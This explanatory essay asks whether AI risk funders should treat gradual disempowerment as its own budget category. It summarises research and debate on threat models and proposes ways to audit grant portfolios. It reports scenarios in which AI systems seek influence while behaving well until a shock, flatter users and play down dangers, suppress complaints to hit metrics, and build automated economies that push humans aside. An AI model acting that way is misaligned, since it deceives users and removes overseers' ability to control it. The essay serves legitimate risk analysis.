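# Should gradual disempowerment have its own category in an AI risk budget?

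## What gradual disempowerment is and what a budget category does

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, as AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step. It can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and argued that it could end in a permanent catastrophe for humanity. Donors who fund work on AI risk now have to decide where, if anywhere, the problem belongs in their budgets.

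A hypothetical funder divides its AI budget among misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers or operators did not intend), misuse (people using AI to do deliberate harm) and power concentration (a person or small group using AI to gain control over others). Two political economists ask it to fund a study of how voters could keep control of a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. The proposal involves neither misaligned AI nor deliberate harm, so the misalignment and misuse officers see it as outside their areas. The power concentration officer thinks the topic is close to hers, but the applicants describe no group trying to seize control. Each officer could reasonably refer the proposal to another, and if all three do, the study gets no money even though nobody has judged it weak.

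Real funders are more flexible than that. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, gave malicious misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems as its examples of catastrophic harm, but the funder said it would consider exceptional proposals outside its listed subjects. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability*, another call for proposals, includes the question of how people stay in control as they delegate more to AI. So work on gradual disempowerment more often fits a funder's categories poorly than is excluded outright.

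### The argument

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people control them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They think a larger reason is that institutions cannot run without people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. The paper calls the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and argues that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

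Tax revenue illustrates the mechanism. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and it relies on most of them paying without constant coercion. The paper draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for labour, taxes and soldiers helped to make states more inclusive. If AI systems take over most of the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy, the profits of companies that run AI grow, and the government comes to depend on taxes on those profits. Educating citizens then no longer pays for itself, and the government has less financial reason to listen to people who bring in little revenue.

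Political scientists call countries "rentier states" when their governments live largely on outside income, such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments grow more independent of their citizens when they need them less. Kulveit also makes the comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where he observes that oil states tend to be authoritarian. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, relies on the same comparison and urges legislators to pass the tax before governments lose all incentive to look after their people. This remedy is odd, because taxing AI is how a government would come to live on AI income.

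The comparison with oil states is suggestive but little more. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and its government still taxes wages. However, an AI-funded state could be worse than any oil state in one respect. Rulers with oil money still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or side with a crowd, and a government that automates those jobs as well loses that check on its power.

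A failure in the economy, the state or culture can weaken the safeguards in the other two, because influence passes between them whether or not it helps people. For example, if voters got the government to share out the AI profits, even generously, citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the repair to the economy relies more on the state just as the state's own reasons to care about citizens are weakening. Similarly, if people ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI-generated media, they give it power over what they read and hear. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

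Elections could continue through all of this. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, describes three ways in which people lose their say: someone automates a decision they used to make, AI systems in effect join the group that decides, or AI systems select the options that people choose from. He calls the third agenda control and thinks it is the subtlest, because nobody sees the options the AI left out. For example, a finance minister in the AI-funded state might choose freely among three budgets that AI had drafted.

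Competition makes it hard to refuse to take part. CBS News illustrates this with a hammer manufacturer whose owner doesn't want to lay off her staff. A rival buys robots, customers buy the cheaper hammers, and she must do the same as her rival or close. Armies face the same pressure from enemy armies. Falling wages might not give early warning, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and his co-authors, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

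Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic and political influence keeps falling, though they may be richer than today, so prosperity doesn't rule it out. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

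The case for all this rests on reasoning and historical parallels. No experiment supports it, and at least two of its assumptions are weak. The first is that AI will replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while governments and firms still needed many human workers, much of their dependence on people would remain. The second assumption is that the loss would be irreversible, though people have recovered lost political rights before. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that those recoveries took place in societies that still ran on human effort. Their reply is reasonable, but there is no case to test it against.

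### How it differs from neighbouring risks

Gradual disempowerment is most easily confused with misalignment, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. Kulveit and his co-authors write of a "misaligned economy" and "misaligned states", meaning institutions that have stopped giving people what they want. As a budget category, misalignment means work on AI systems with unintended goals. For example, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. In the AI-funded state, by contrast, every system may do just what its operator asked, so even completely successful misalignment research could leave that state unchanged.

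Misuse requires a wrongdoer, such as someone who uses AI to design a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Neither the owner of the hammer factory nor the finance minister is a wrongdoer.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes such concentration as a small group gaining durable control over everyone else's lives. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such group, if decisions pass to AI systems that no person effectively directs. But the two risks overlap. Longview lists governments that depend on AI income and lose their fiscal tie to citizens among the conditions that make despotism more likely. The two political economists could probably have applied there if they had presented their work as a defence against despotism.

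Structural risk is the concept closest to gradual disempowerment. It means harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, where no single actor's intent or system's fault explains it. The idea goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts who sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents looked only at the last step before the harm. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet on one prominent (and disputed) reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into hasty, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war. By their test, a risk is structural if it would stay about the same had one person behaved better, whereas a more careful engineer would prevent an accident and stopping a criminal would prevent misuse.

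Gradual disempowerment passes this test easily, since the hammer factory's owner changes nothing by holding out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. But structural risk covers much more. For example, AI could make hidden nuclear submarines easier to find, which could lead a nervous government to strike first. A programme officer for structural risk might therefore have to compare a study of tax politics with one on submarine detection. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that structural risk would have vague boundaries if treated as a category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered it as a perspective to use alongside the others, and did not have a budget in mind.

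### What a budget category does

A budget category is a named part of a budget with its own money, criteria or evaluators. It can do four things for a subject, and a funder may want only some of them.

A budget category can reserve money. The strictest form is a set-aside, which the funder cannot move to another category during the budget period. A looser form is a published estimate. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, expected to distribute $6 million to $12 million through the Main Track of its 2025 round. Under a set-aside for gradual disempowerment, the two political economists would compete only with other people working on the same problem and would not have to beat the best project on AI deception.

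A budget category can also determine who evaluates applications. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains why the fund added separate tracks for freedom and fairness in 2024, each with its own evaluators. Its staff thought that a bipartisan consensus could under-represent values championed mainly by one political side, so they gave each value evaluators who hold it. Evaluators in all three tracks can still consider every eligible application. For gradual disempowerment, the corresponding worry is about expertise, because a machine learning engineer may not be able to tell a good study of taxation and democracy from a bad one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists in this field because they study how bad outcomes come about without anyone intending them.

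The criteria for judging proposals matter as much as who judges them. Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals that focused tightly on power concentration and would produce useful results in months rather than years, though it was also open to long projects. Boudreaux wants researchers to track over time how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. Such a project becomes more informative the longer it runs. It would look thin if judged on its first six months, and a category with its own criteria could allow for that.

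Finally, a category tells applicants what the funder wants. Researchers write proposals for money they know about, and Coefficient Giving told applicants to expect less enthusiasm for subjects it had not listed. If no funder asks for work on gradual disempowerment, few people will propose any, and a funder looking at the applications may conclude that there is nothing to fund.

These functions don't always occur together. Coefficient Giving's AI governance call specified subjects and criteria, but the funder set no minimum or maximum number of grants and meant to fund whatever cleared its general bar. A funder could likewise invite proposals on gradual disempowerment without reserving money for them.

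### Splitting money among outlooks and among risks

Some large funders already divide their budgets on principle. One such principle is worldview diversification, which means splitting a budget among several plausible worldviews instead of backing only the most likely one. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out this policy for the Open Philanthropy Project, since renamed Coefficient Giving. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and methods that favours one kind of giving. For example, farm animal charities rank far above malaria nets for someone who thinks that chickens matter morally, but have no value for someone who thinks they don't.

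Karnofsky's case for spreading money across worldviews rests partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a first sum of money does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while spreading them evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky adds that spreading the money makes sense only when the worldviews are roughly comparable in value, and that if one were a thousand times better than the rest, it should get everything.

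*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, relies more on the philosophical claim that there may be no common scale for comparing, say, a chicken's suffering with a lower risk of human extinction. The funder admits that this claim is controversial. It now works with four worldviews, one of which is the prevention of global catastrophes.

A funder that divides money among AI risks is usually working within that one worldview. Misalignment and gradual disempowerment both threaten humanity's future, and most of the disagreement between their advocates concerns the factual questions of how likely each is, how soon it might come, and whether money would help. A funder can in principle compare these on a single scale, so the claim that no scale exists gives little support to a separate category here. Diminishing returns do apply, but they are a reason to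 spread the money, and a single committee that always funded the best remaining proposal would spread it without separate categories.

Part of the disagreement does resemble a clash of worldviews, because whether a rich, safe and powerless humanity has suffered a catastrophe is a question of values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that any assessment of lost influence involves judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. An evaluator who cares only about survival and comfort will rate relative disempowerment far below extinction, even with more data.

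A funder considering a separate category therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether including gradual disempowerment in a wider category, such as misalignment or structural risk, hides it, so that good proposals go unwritten or are rejected for reasons unrelated to their merit. The second is whether a separate category would move money to where the next dollar does more good. Spending figures cannot answer the second question, because a new budget line will attract money whether or not the money is better spent there.

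## Deciding which failures belong in the category

Neither question has an answer until the funder can say which failures count as gradual disempowerment. The definition alone doesn't settle this, because most AI disasters involve some loss of human influence, and most stories of gradual loss contain an AI that misbehaves or a group that comes out ahead. Three questions do most of the sorting:

1. Rebellion: did an AI act against its operator to gain power?
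2. Seizure: did a person or group set out to seize control?
3. Obedience: would the outcome still occur if every AI did what its operator asked?

A failure clearly belongs in the gradual disempowerment category only if no AI rebels, nobody seizes power, and the harm would happen even if the AI systems obeyed. Rebellion points to misalignment, as does harm that better-behaved AI would have prevented. A seizure of power points to power concentration. The AI-funded state meets all three conditions because its systems obey, nobody plans a takeover, and citizens still lose their leverage.

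The questions work only for failures in which people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture. Without that condition, the case of a terrorist who used an AI to design a virus would also pass, because no AI rebelled, he wanted to kill people rather than rule them, and the AI followed his instructions. A funder should set aside such cases of misuse before asking the questions.

"Asked" also has to mean "meant", because misalignment covers goals that operators did not intend, and otherwise the same projects would fall under both categories. Suppose a shop owner tells her AI to raise profits, and it does so by tricking elderly customers into subscriptions they don't want. The AI did what she said but not what she meant, so the failure counts as misalignment. But if she would have approved of the trick, the AI was obedient, and the fault lies with her or with a market that rewards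 her.

### Sorting the published stories

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. In the scenario it describes, institutions get much better at hitting their measured targets as machine learning spreads, but drift away from what the targets stood for. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

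Nothing rebels in this story and nobody seizes power, but the AI does badly on obedience, because a police chief who wanted less crime and got fewer complaints didn't get what he meant. Christiano presents the story as a danger "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if developers can't build AI that tries to do what its operators want, so his version belongs under misalignment. The story would not belong there if the police chief cared mainly about complaint figures because his job depended on them, since an AI that suppressed complaints would then be obeying him. Many real officials and managers are in that position, so a proposal about this kind of failure deserves a second look before anyone refers it to the alignment officer.

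The essay's other half is easier to classify because it describes rebellion. In it, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until some shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story with no single culprit. Companies that use software to do their managers' work outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade with one another faster than any human regulator can follow, and eventually they need nothing from anyone outside their network, which Critch calls the production web. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't stop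 them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, countries that regulate lightly boom, and strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant: one person may wander off and different people may take the lead, but the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

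Rebellion and seizure play little part in the production web, but it is unclear whether the AI systems obey. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, and that people eventually realise these objectives conflict with human survival. If they didn't conflict, it isn't obvious what would go wrong. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and join the same network, but it would stop short of using up the shareholders' oxygen. The story clearly belongs in the category only if competition keeps shareholders from holding back, because a company that restrained itself would lose its market to a rival. Critch accepts both readings. He would give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and would also ease the competitive pressure, and he considers both arguably necessary. An alignment budget would pay for work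 on the preferences but probably not for work on the competition.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later sorted large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. "Diffusion of responsibility", in which automated processes do harm and no one in particular is to blame, fits the category best, and the production web is a good example. "Willful indifference", in which a company knows that its product does harm and carries on, can also qualify, because it requires only a profit motive and a product that does what it is told. Weaponisation by criminals or states is misuse. For the remaining types, in which an AI's effects turn out bigger or worse than its makers expected, a funder would have to look at the details, since an AI can do exactly what its makers meant and still surprise them.

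The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects catastrophe to build up from many smaller harms. As Petr Jedlička summarises her account in *Why do we need social singularity?*, these include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they wear down institutions until society collapses permanently. This scenario is gradual, but not all of it fits the category. The biological threats are misuse, and a government that spies on its citizens to stay in power is a case of seizure. The economic disruption could be temporary. The outcome also differs from disempowerment, because people might still run whatever was left of a collapsed society. A funder could therefore accept some projects based on her account without accepting the whole scenario.

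### Three hard cases

Published stories have an ending, but grant proposals mostly describe a situation partway through, so a funder needs to decide how much of the story has to meet the test. Under a strict rule, a failure counts only if the answers are no, no and yes throughout. Under a loose rule, it counts if the step-by-step replacement of people made the harm possible, even if a misaligned AI or an ambitious general then caused it.

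| Case | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| A firm drops human review because its rivals did | Counts only for influence that people lose even when the AI makes no mistakes | Counts |
| A coup succeeds easily because the country already depends on AI | Doesn't count (power concentration) | The earlier dependence counts |
| Users come to obey an AI assistant | Counts if the assistant behaves as its maker meant | Counts |

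An insurance company that pays people to check its AI's decisions on claims might stop if its rivals stopped checking and settled claims in minutes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down human oversight in this way. The company's loss depends on what the reviewers did. If they caught mistakes, such as valid claims that the AI rejected against company policy, a better-aligned AI could replace them without loss, and the case counts as misalignment under the strict rule. But some reviewers also argued with the policy, or quietly paid a widow who didn't qualify under it. An AI that applies the policy perfectly removes that influence, and if every insurer buys one, the influence disappears from the whole industry. Under the strict rule, only this loss belongs in the category. Under the loose rule, the category would also fund research on cheaper ways to check AI decisions, which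 an alignment budget could support instead.

The strict rule excludes coups because someone sets out to seize control. But suppose an army replaces most of its soldiers and clerks with AI over twenty years to save money, and a general then takes over the country using a few passwords. Nobody replaced the staff in order to make a coup possible. Under the loose rule, the category could fund work on which military jobs people should keep, while under the strict rule the power concentration budget would have to pay for it.

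*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, treats gradual drift and coups as different routes to a similar outcome. In the drift, elites let markets and culture take their course, and everyone else loses influence without anyone seizing it. The author worries more about coups because they would concentrate power more extremely.

Intent can be hard to establish, too. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that the slower things change, the less difference there is between grabbing power and growing to avoid being outcompeted. He asks whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. Asking whether someone seized power is therefore a poor way to classify a firm that grows for thirty years, even though it works well for a general with passwords.

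The assistant is hard to classify because its operator could be either the company that sells it or the person who uses it. Suppose the company has it flatter users to keep them using the product, and they start doing what it suggests. This benefits the company at the users' expense. Because the company intended the flattery, this isn't misalignment, and the case passes the strict rule if users lose enough of their say over their own affairs. If the company wanted honest advice and its training accidentally produced flattery, the case belongs under misalignment.

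How readily people would obey such a system is uncertain. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. This is weak evidence about whether adults would follow an assistant's advice. Jedlička also expects some people to resist any assistant that seems to limit their freedom. Duvenaud draws a comparison with Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political subjects but still the best source for most people. People could likewise keep relying on an assistant after noticing its bias.

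If the assistant's advice is honest and good, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, and compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions. A funder who agrees will see little point in a project that helps people rely less on AI, but one who thinks people should run their own affairs, even badly, may want to pay for it. The three questions can't settle this disagreement, because they concern how an outcome came about, not whether it is bad.

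### Whether alignment already covers the problem

The main argument against a separate category is that successful alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment. If AI systems are truthful and serve the people who use them, those people will ask where things are heading, learn that they are about to lose control, and get help preventing it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in response to the paper. Duvenaud called it an obvious one that he and his co-authors hadn't directly addressed.

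Greenblatt doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power, so each has a selfish reason to reject any arrangement that would end it, even if they don't cooperate with each other. An aligned AI would tell them which arrangements those are. Competition might waste a lot of resources, but he sees no reason why that would move control from people to machines.

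He concedes that power could end up very unequally divided among people and that industry could destroy most of the natural world. He also accepts that AI systems loyal to an institution's mission, rather than to any person, would be dangerous.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar case in economic terms. If wages disappear, the income goes to the companies' owners, who are people. Competition doesn't require them to give up ownership, because an owner can leave an AI to make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. The author finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could lose power this way. They are few, they could get truthful AI if they wanted it, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite successful alignment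 are about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, but reached that number after a couple of days' thought, without a calculation to support it.

In a forum comment, Duvenaud himself seems to concede the point, describing gradual disempowerment as "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He credits Greenblatt and others with the reasoning that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem on behalf of that person or organisation.

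Duvenaud's concession is smaller than it looks, because he was only comparing the problem with the risk that AI systems turn on people. He also suggested that the comparison might not matter much, since the problem overlaps with alignment and the two problems may need different skills. If they do, an alignment officer could be the wrong person to judge this work even if it is formally part of alignment. So his comment gives some support both to including the subject in alignment and to giving it its own evaluators.

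Duvenaud's direct reply to Greenblatt is that even fully aligned AI representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose, for example, that two countries decide each year whether human officials must approve what their armies' AI systems do. With made-up numbers, each country gets 3 units of benefit if both keep the officials and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. An honest adviser who takes the other country's choice as given has to recommend dropping the officials, because 4 beats 3 if the other country keeps its officials and 2 beats 1 if it doesn't. If both countries follow this advice, each gets 2 instead of 3, even though the advice to each was sound.

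Good advisers would foresee this and propose a treaty. The treaty is worth 1 unit a year to each country, so it fails if inspections cost more than that. Duvenaud thinks much depends on this cost. People may be fine if coordination is cheap, but they may knowingly enter the trap if it is expensive.

Repeated dealings help deter cheating. If each country threatens to drop its officials permanently after the other's first breach, a country that cheats gains 1 unit this year and loses 1 in every later year. Cheating then isn't worthwhile for a country that values each year at least half as much as the year before. But the threat won't work if one year without officials is enough to win a permanent military lead.

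It's unclear whether better AI makes such treaties easier. Duvenaud sees the central factual question in the dispute as whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he says he isn't certain of the answer. Brilliant AI diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also rush to make binding threats before the other side does. A weaker country might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because it expects to lose out later.

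Even a failed treaty falls well short of disempowerment. Both governments in the example are worse off, but both still govern, which is Greenblatt's point about waste. The outcome Duvenaud fears requires each failure to make the next one harder to avoid. That could happen if the dismissed officials were the only people who knew how to run the army without AI.

Duvenaud uses an analogy to try to show how losses could build up. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some have human representatives who work honestly for their interests. Other people and organisations in the city don't serve the monkeys and pursue growth and security instead. The representatives see what is happening but can't create wealth as well as people who work for themselves, and they gradually become a small, weak constituency. Taxes and rising land prices eventually force even the monkeys with index funds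 to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

The analogy illustrates well how representation can be honest and still not be enough, but it depends on a city full of people who don't work for any monkey. If everyone in the city worked for one monkey or another, the forest would only change hands among the monkeys, and some of them would still be rich. Greenblatt and Duvenaud therefore disagree partly about whom AI systems will serve.

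An AI that faithfully serves a ministry or a company may not serve any particular person's interests. Duvenaud imagines a government whose factions fight over its AI's goals and keep editing its instructions. The AI ends up with muddled aims that favour the growth of some power structure, and everyone else permanently loses their influence. Greenblatt agreed that AI with a target so far from humanity's interests could cause an existential catastrophe, but he considers this unlikely because he expects the people who run powerful institutions to ask for advice before those institutions have misled them.

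Greenblatt has to assume that AI will answer to people who ask for its advice and act on it, and that coordination failures will waste resources without taking control away from everyone. Duvenaud has to assume that agreements will stay hard to reach even with superb negotiators, and that the losses will build up until they reach the people at the top. Both argue from thought experiments, and their assumptions are not easy to test in advance.

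Another case falls between full alignment and rebellion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which about twenty companies build leading AI models and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers, and most customers prefer this. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and found fewer companies, so they lose influence or change their beliefs to fit their work. The author found this version more convincing than expected, but doubts that half-aligned AI would last. Millions of fast AI researchers would meanwhile be working on alignment, and they would probably be either good enough to improve it further or bad enough to be dangerous in the usual way. Under the strict rule, this case belongs under misalignment unless the companies wanted the flattery. Even so, an alignment officer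 might not want to fund research into why customers prefer flattering assistants, because it is a study of markets.

### Whether people would let it happen

Greenblatt and Duvenaud mostly discuss what people would do with good advice. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He complains that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes the risks worse. Strikes, new political parties, regulation and revolts could all slow or reverse the process.

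He names several mechanisms. One is how people interpret events. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, and a widespread belief that AI is taking over could likewise change politics before AI takes over anything. Another is organised resistance. His examples include the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Institutions also matter. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which is hard to reconcile with a single global decline. He can also imagine open conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

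These are fair complaints about *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers how people gradually lose influence much more fully than who would fight to keep it. They apply less well to the older stories. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be poorly aimed and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. In the version of Critch's production web with automated banks, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find they can't without a civil war.

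Kulveit and colleagues also answered part of the criticism in advance, arguing that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it because failures spread between the economy, the state and culture.

None of this explains why resistance would have to fail in every country. The best available answer is again competition, since a country that keeps people in charge has to survive alongside countries that don't. The history of resistance isn't very reassuring either. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and similar movements often had only short-lived effects, and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

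His critique is mainly about how likely these failures are, but it also affects which ones belong in the category. Suppose AI puts millions of people out of work, they revolt, and the government uses the emergency to rule by force. The drift into mass unemployment passes the strict rule, but the dictatorship doesn't. A funder who applied the rule only to the dictatorship would assign the whole case to power concentration, and then perhaps nobody would look at the years before the revolt, when intervention would have been easier.

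### Where each position puts the boundary

If Greenblatt is right, a strict category shrinks but still contains the outcome he concedes, in which most people lose their influence to owners and officials. As long as those owners never set out to take control and their AI does what they mean, the answers to the three questions are no, no and yes, so the outcome counts as gradual disempowerment because of how it comes about. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* classifies it as power concentration because of how it ends. A funder who prefers to sort by endings could move these projects to the power concentration budget and do without a separate category, but only if the power concentration officer will accept a proposal in which nobody is trying to seize power.

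If Duvenaud is right about coordination, the category also includes failures in which presidents and chief executives lose control along with everyone else. Work on these failures would cover treaties, inspection, and bargaining between institutions that all have excellent AI advice. This work fits badly under misalignment, because every AI in these scenarios is already aligned, and under power concentration, because no person ends up with the power.

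Jedlička's position widens the category in a different way. If resistance can change the outcome, research on unions, political parties and regulators, and on how a backlash could turn violent, belongs in the category as much as research on automation does.

The loose rule would suit a funder who doesn't want to wait for these disputes to end, but it brings in oversight research and coup prevention, which other officers already have reason to fund. The officers would then need to agree on who takes the shared projects, or two of them could each leave the same proposal to the other.

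## Finding where funders and risk lists put it now

Once a funder has decided which failures belong in the category, it can check how much work on them it already pays for. Someone has to read the grants one at a time, because programme names don't reliably show what the grants support. A grant for "AI governance" might fund research on how voters keep control of an AI-funded state, or a standard form for reporting software faults.

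### How to audit a portfolio

The auditor first lists every grant from a fixed period, with the amount, the recipient, the dates it covers and the fullest description available. Funders usually announce commitments, which can run for several years, so an audit of annual spending should count a three-year grant of $3 million as $1 million a year. Money that passes through an intermediary can be counted twice. If a foundation gives $5 million to a smaller fund, which passes it all on to researchers, an auditor who counts both grants will record $10 million instead of $5 million.

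The auditor then gives each grant one tag for the failure the grantee hopes to prevent and another for the kind of work, such as research, drafting policy or training. Asking about rebellion, seizure and obedience is usually enough to settle the first tag, which distinguishes a fellowship for people who study deceptive AI from one for people who study tax politics. The second tag helps a funder notice if all its money for gradual disempowerment goes to essays and none to measurement.

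Some grants need more than one failure tag. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has a profile of extreme power concentration. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post by the profile's author, counts gradual disempowerment among the routes to such concentration, alongside deliberate power grabs. It also lists the work on gradual disempowerment among the best research on power concentration so far. A grant to continue that work could fairly carry both tags. The auditor can split the amount between them, equally if there is no better information, so that the categories don't add up to more than the funder spent.

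Two people should tag every grant independently, ideally one who thinks that successful alignment would solve the problem and one who doesn't. As a made-up example, suppose they tag 100 grants and each marks 20 as addressing gradual disempowerment, with 12 in common. They agree on 84 grants, the 12 that both marked and the 72 that neither did. That figure overstates how well their judgments match, because most grants in an AI portfolio obviously have nothing to do with the subject. Two people who each marked 20 grants at random would agree on about 68 (about 4 marked by both and about 64 by neither).

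Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5, only halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Of the 28 grants that at least one tagger marked, both marked fewer than half.

The auditor should publish the disagreement, giving the total for the 12 grants as the low figure and the total for the 28 as the high one. Making the two taggers settle on a single answer would hide how much depends on judgement. Frequent disagreement also suggests a problem with the category itself, because programme officers will have the same trouble with new proposals.

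The audit should report three totals, even when the taggers agree. The narrow total counts grants whose descriptions name gradual disempowerment or a close equivalent. The middle total adds grants that address how it happens, whatever the applicants call it, such as research on governments that depend on AI income or on keeping human officials in automated agencies. The broad total also includes general work on jobs, democracy and society's resilience to AI.

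A hypothetical funder spends $200 million a year on AI. It gives $1 million to a group that works on gradual disempowerment by name and $9 million to people who study its mechanisms under other names. Another $60 million goes to retraining, cash support and local journalism, and the rest goes to alignment, cybersecurity and preventing pandemics. The narrow total counts only the first grant and is 0.5% of the budget. Adding the research on mechanisms gives a middle total of 5%, and adding the $60 million gives a broad total of 35%. An advocate of a separate category will quote the narrow total and a sceptic will quote the broad one, and both will be accurate because they count different parts of the same budget.

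The narrow total is too low partly because the term is new. Nobody used it in a grant description before "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) made it known, even for work on exactly that problem. A rise in the narrow total may therefore mean only that applicants have changed their wording.

The broad total is too high because much of the work it includes doesn't change how much influence people have. Retraining a laid-off accountant as a nurse helps her a great deal, but it doesn't give her more say over a government that no longer needs her taxes. Cash support could even make her more dependent on the government. The middle total is the most useful of the three, but the taggers will also argue about it most.

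### Where the risk lists put it

A funder drawing up a budget may well borrow headings from risk lists. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to keep AI from severely harming humanity. They group the dangers into four areas according to what would reduce them: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment covers only harm that an AI does knowingly. Mistakes are harms that the AI didn't foresee, as when it overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs repair. They define structural risks by much the same test as Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

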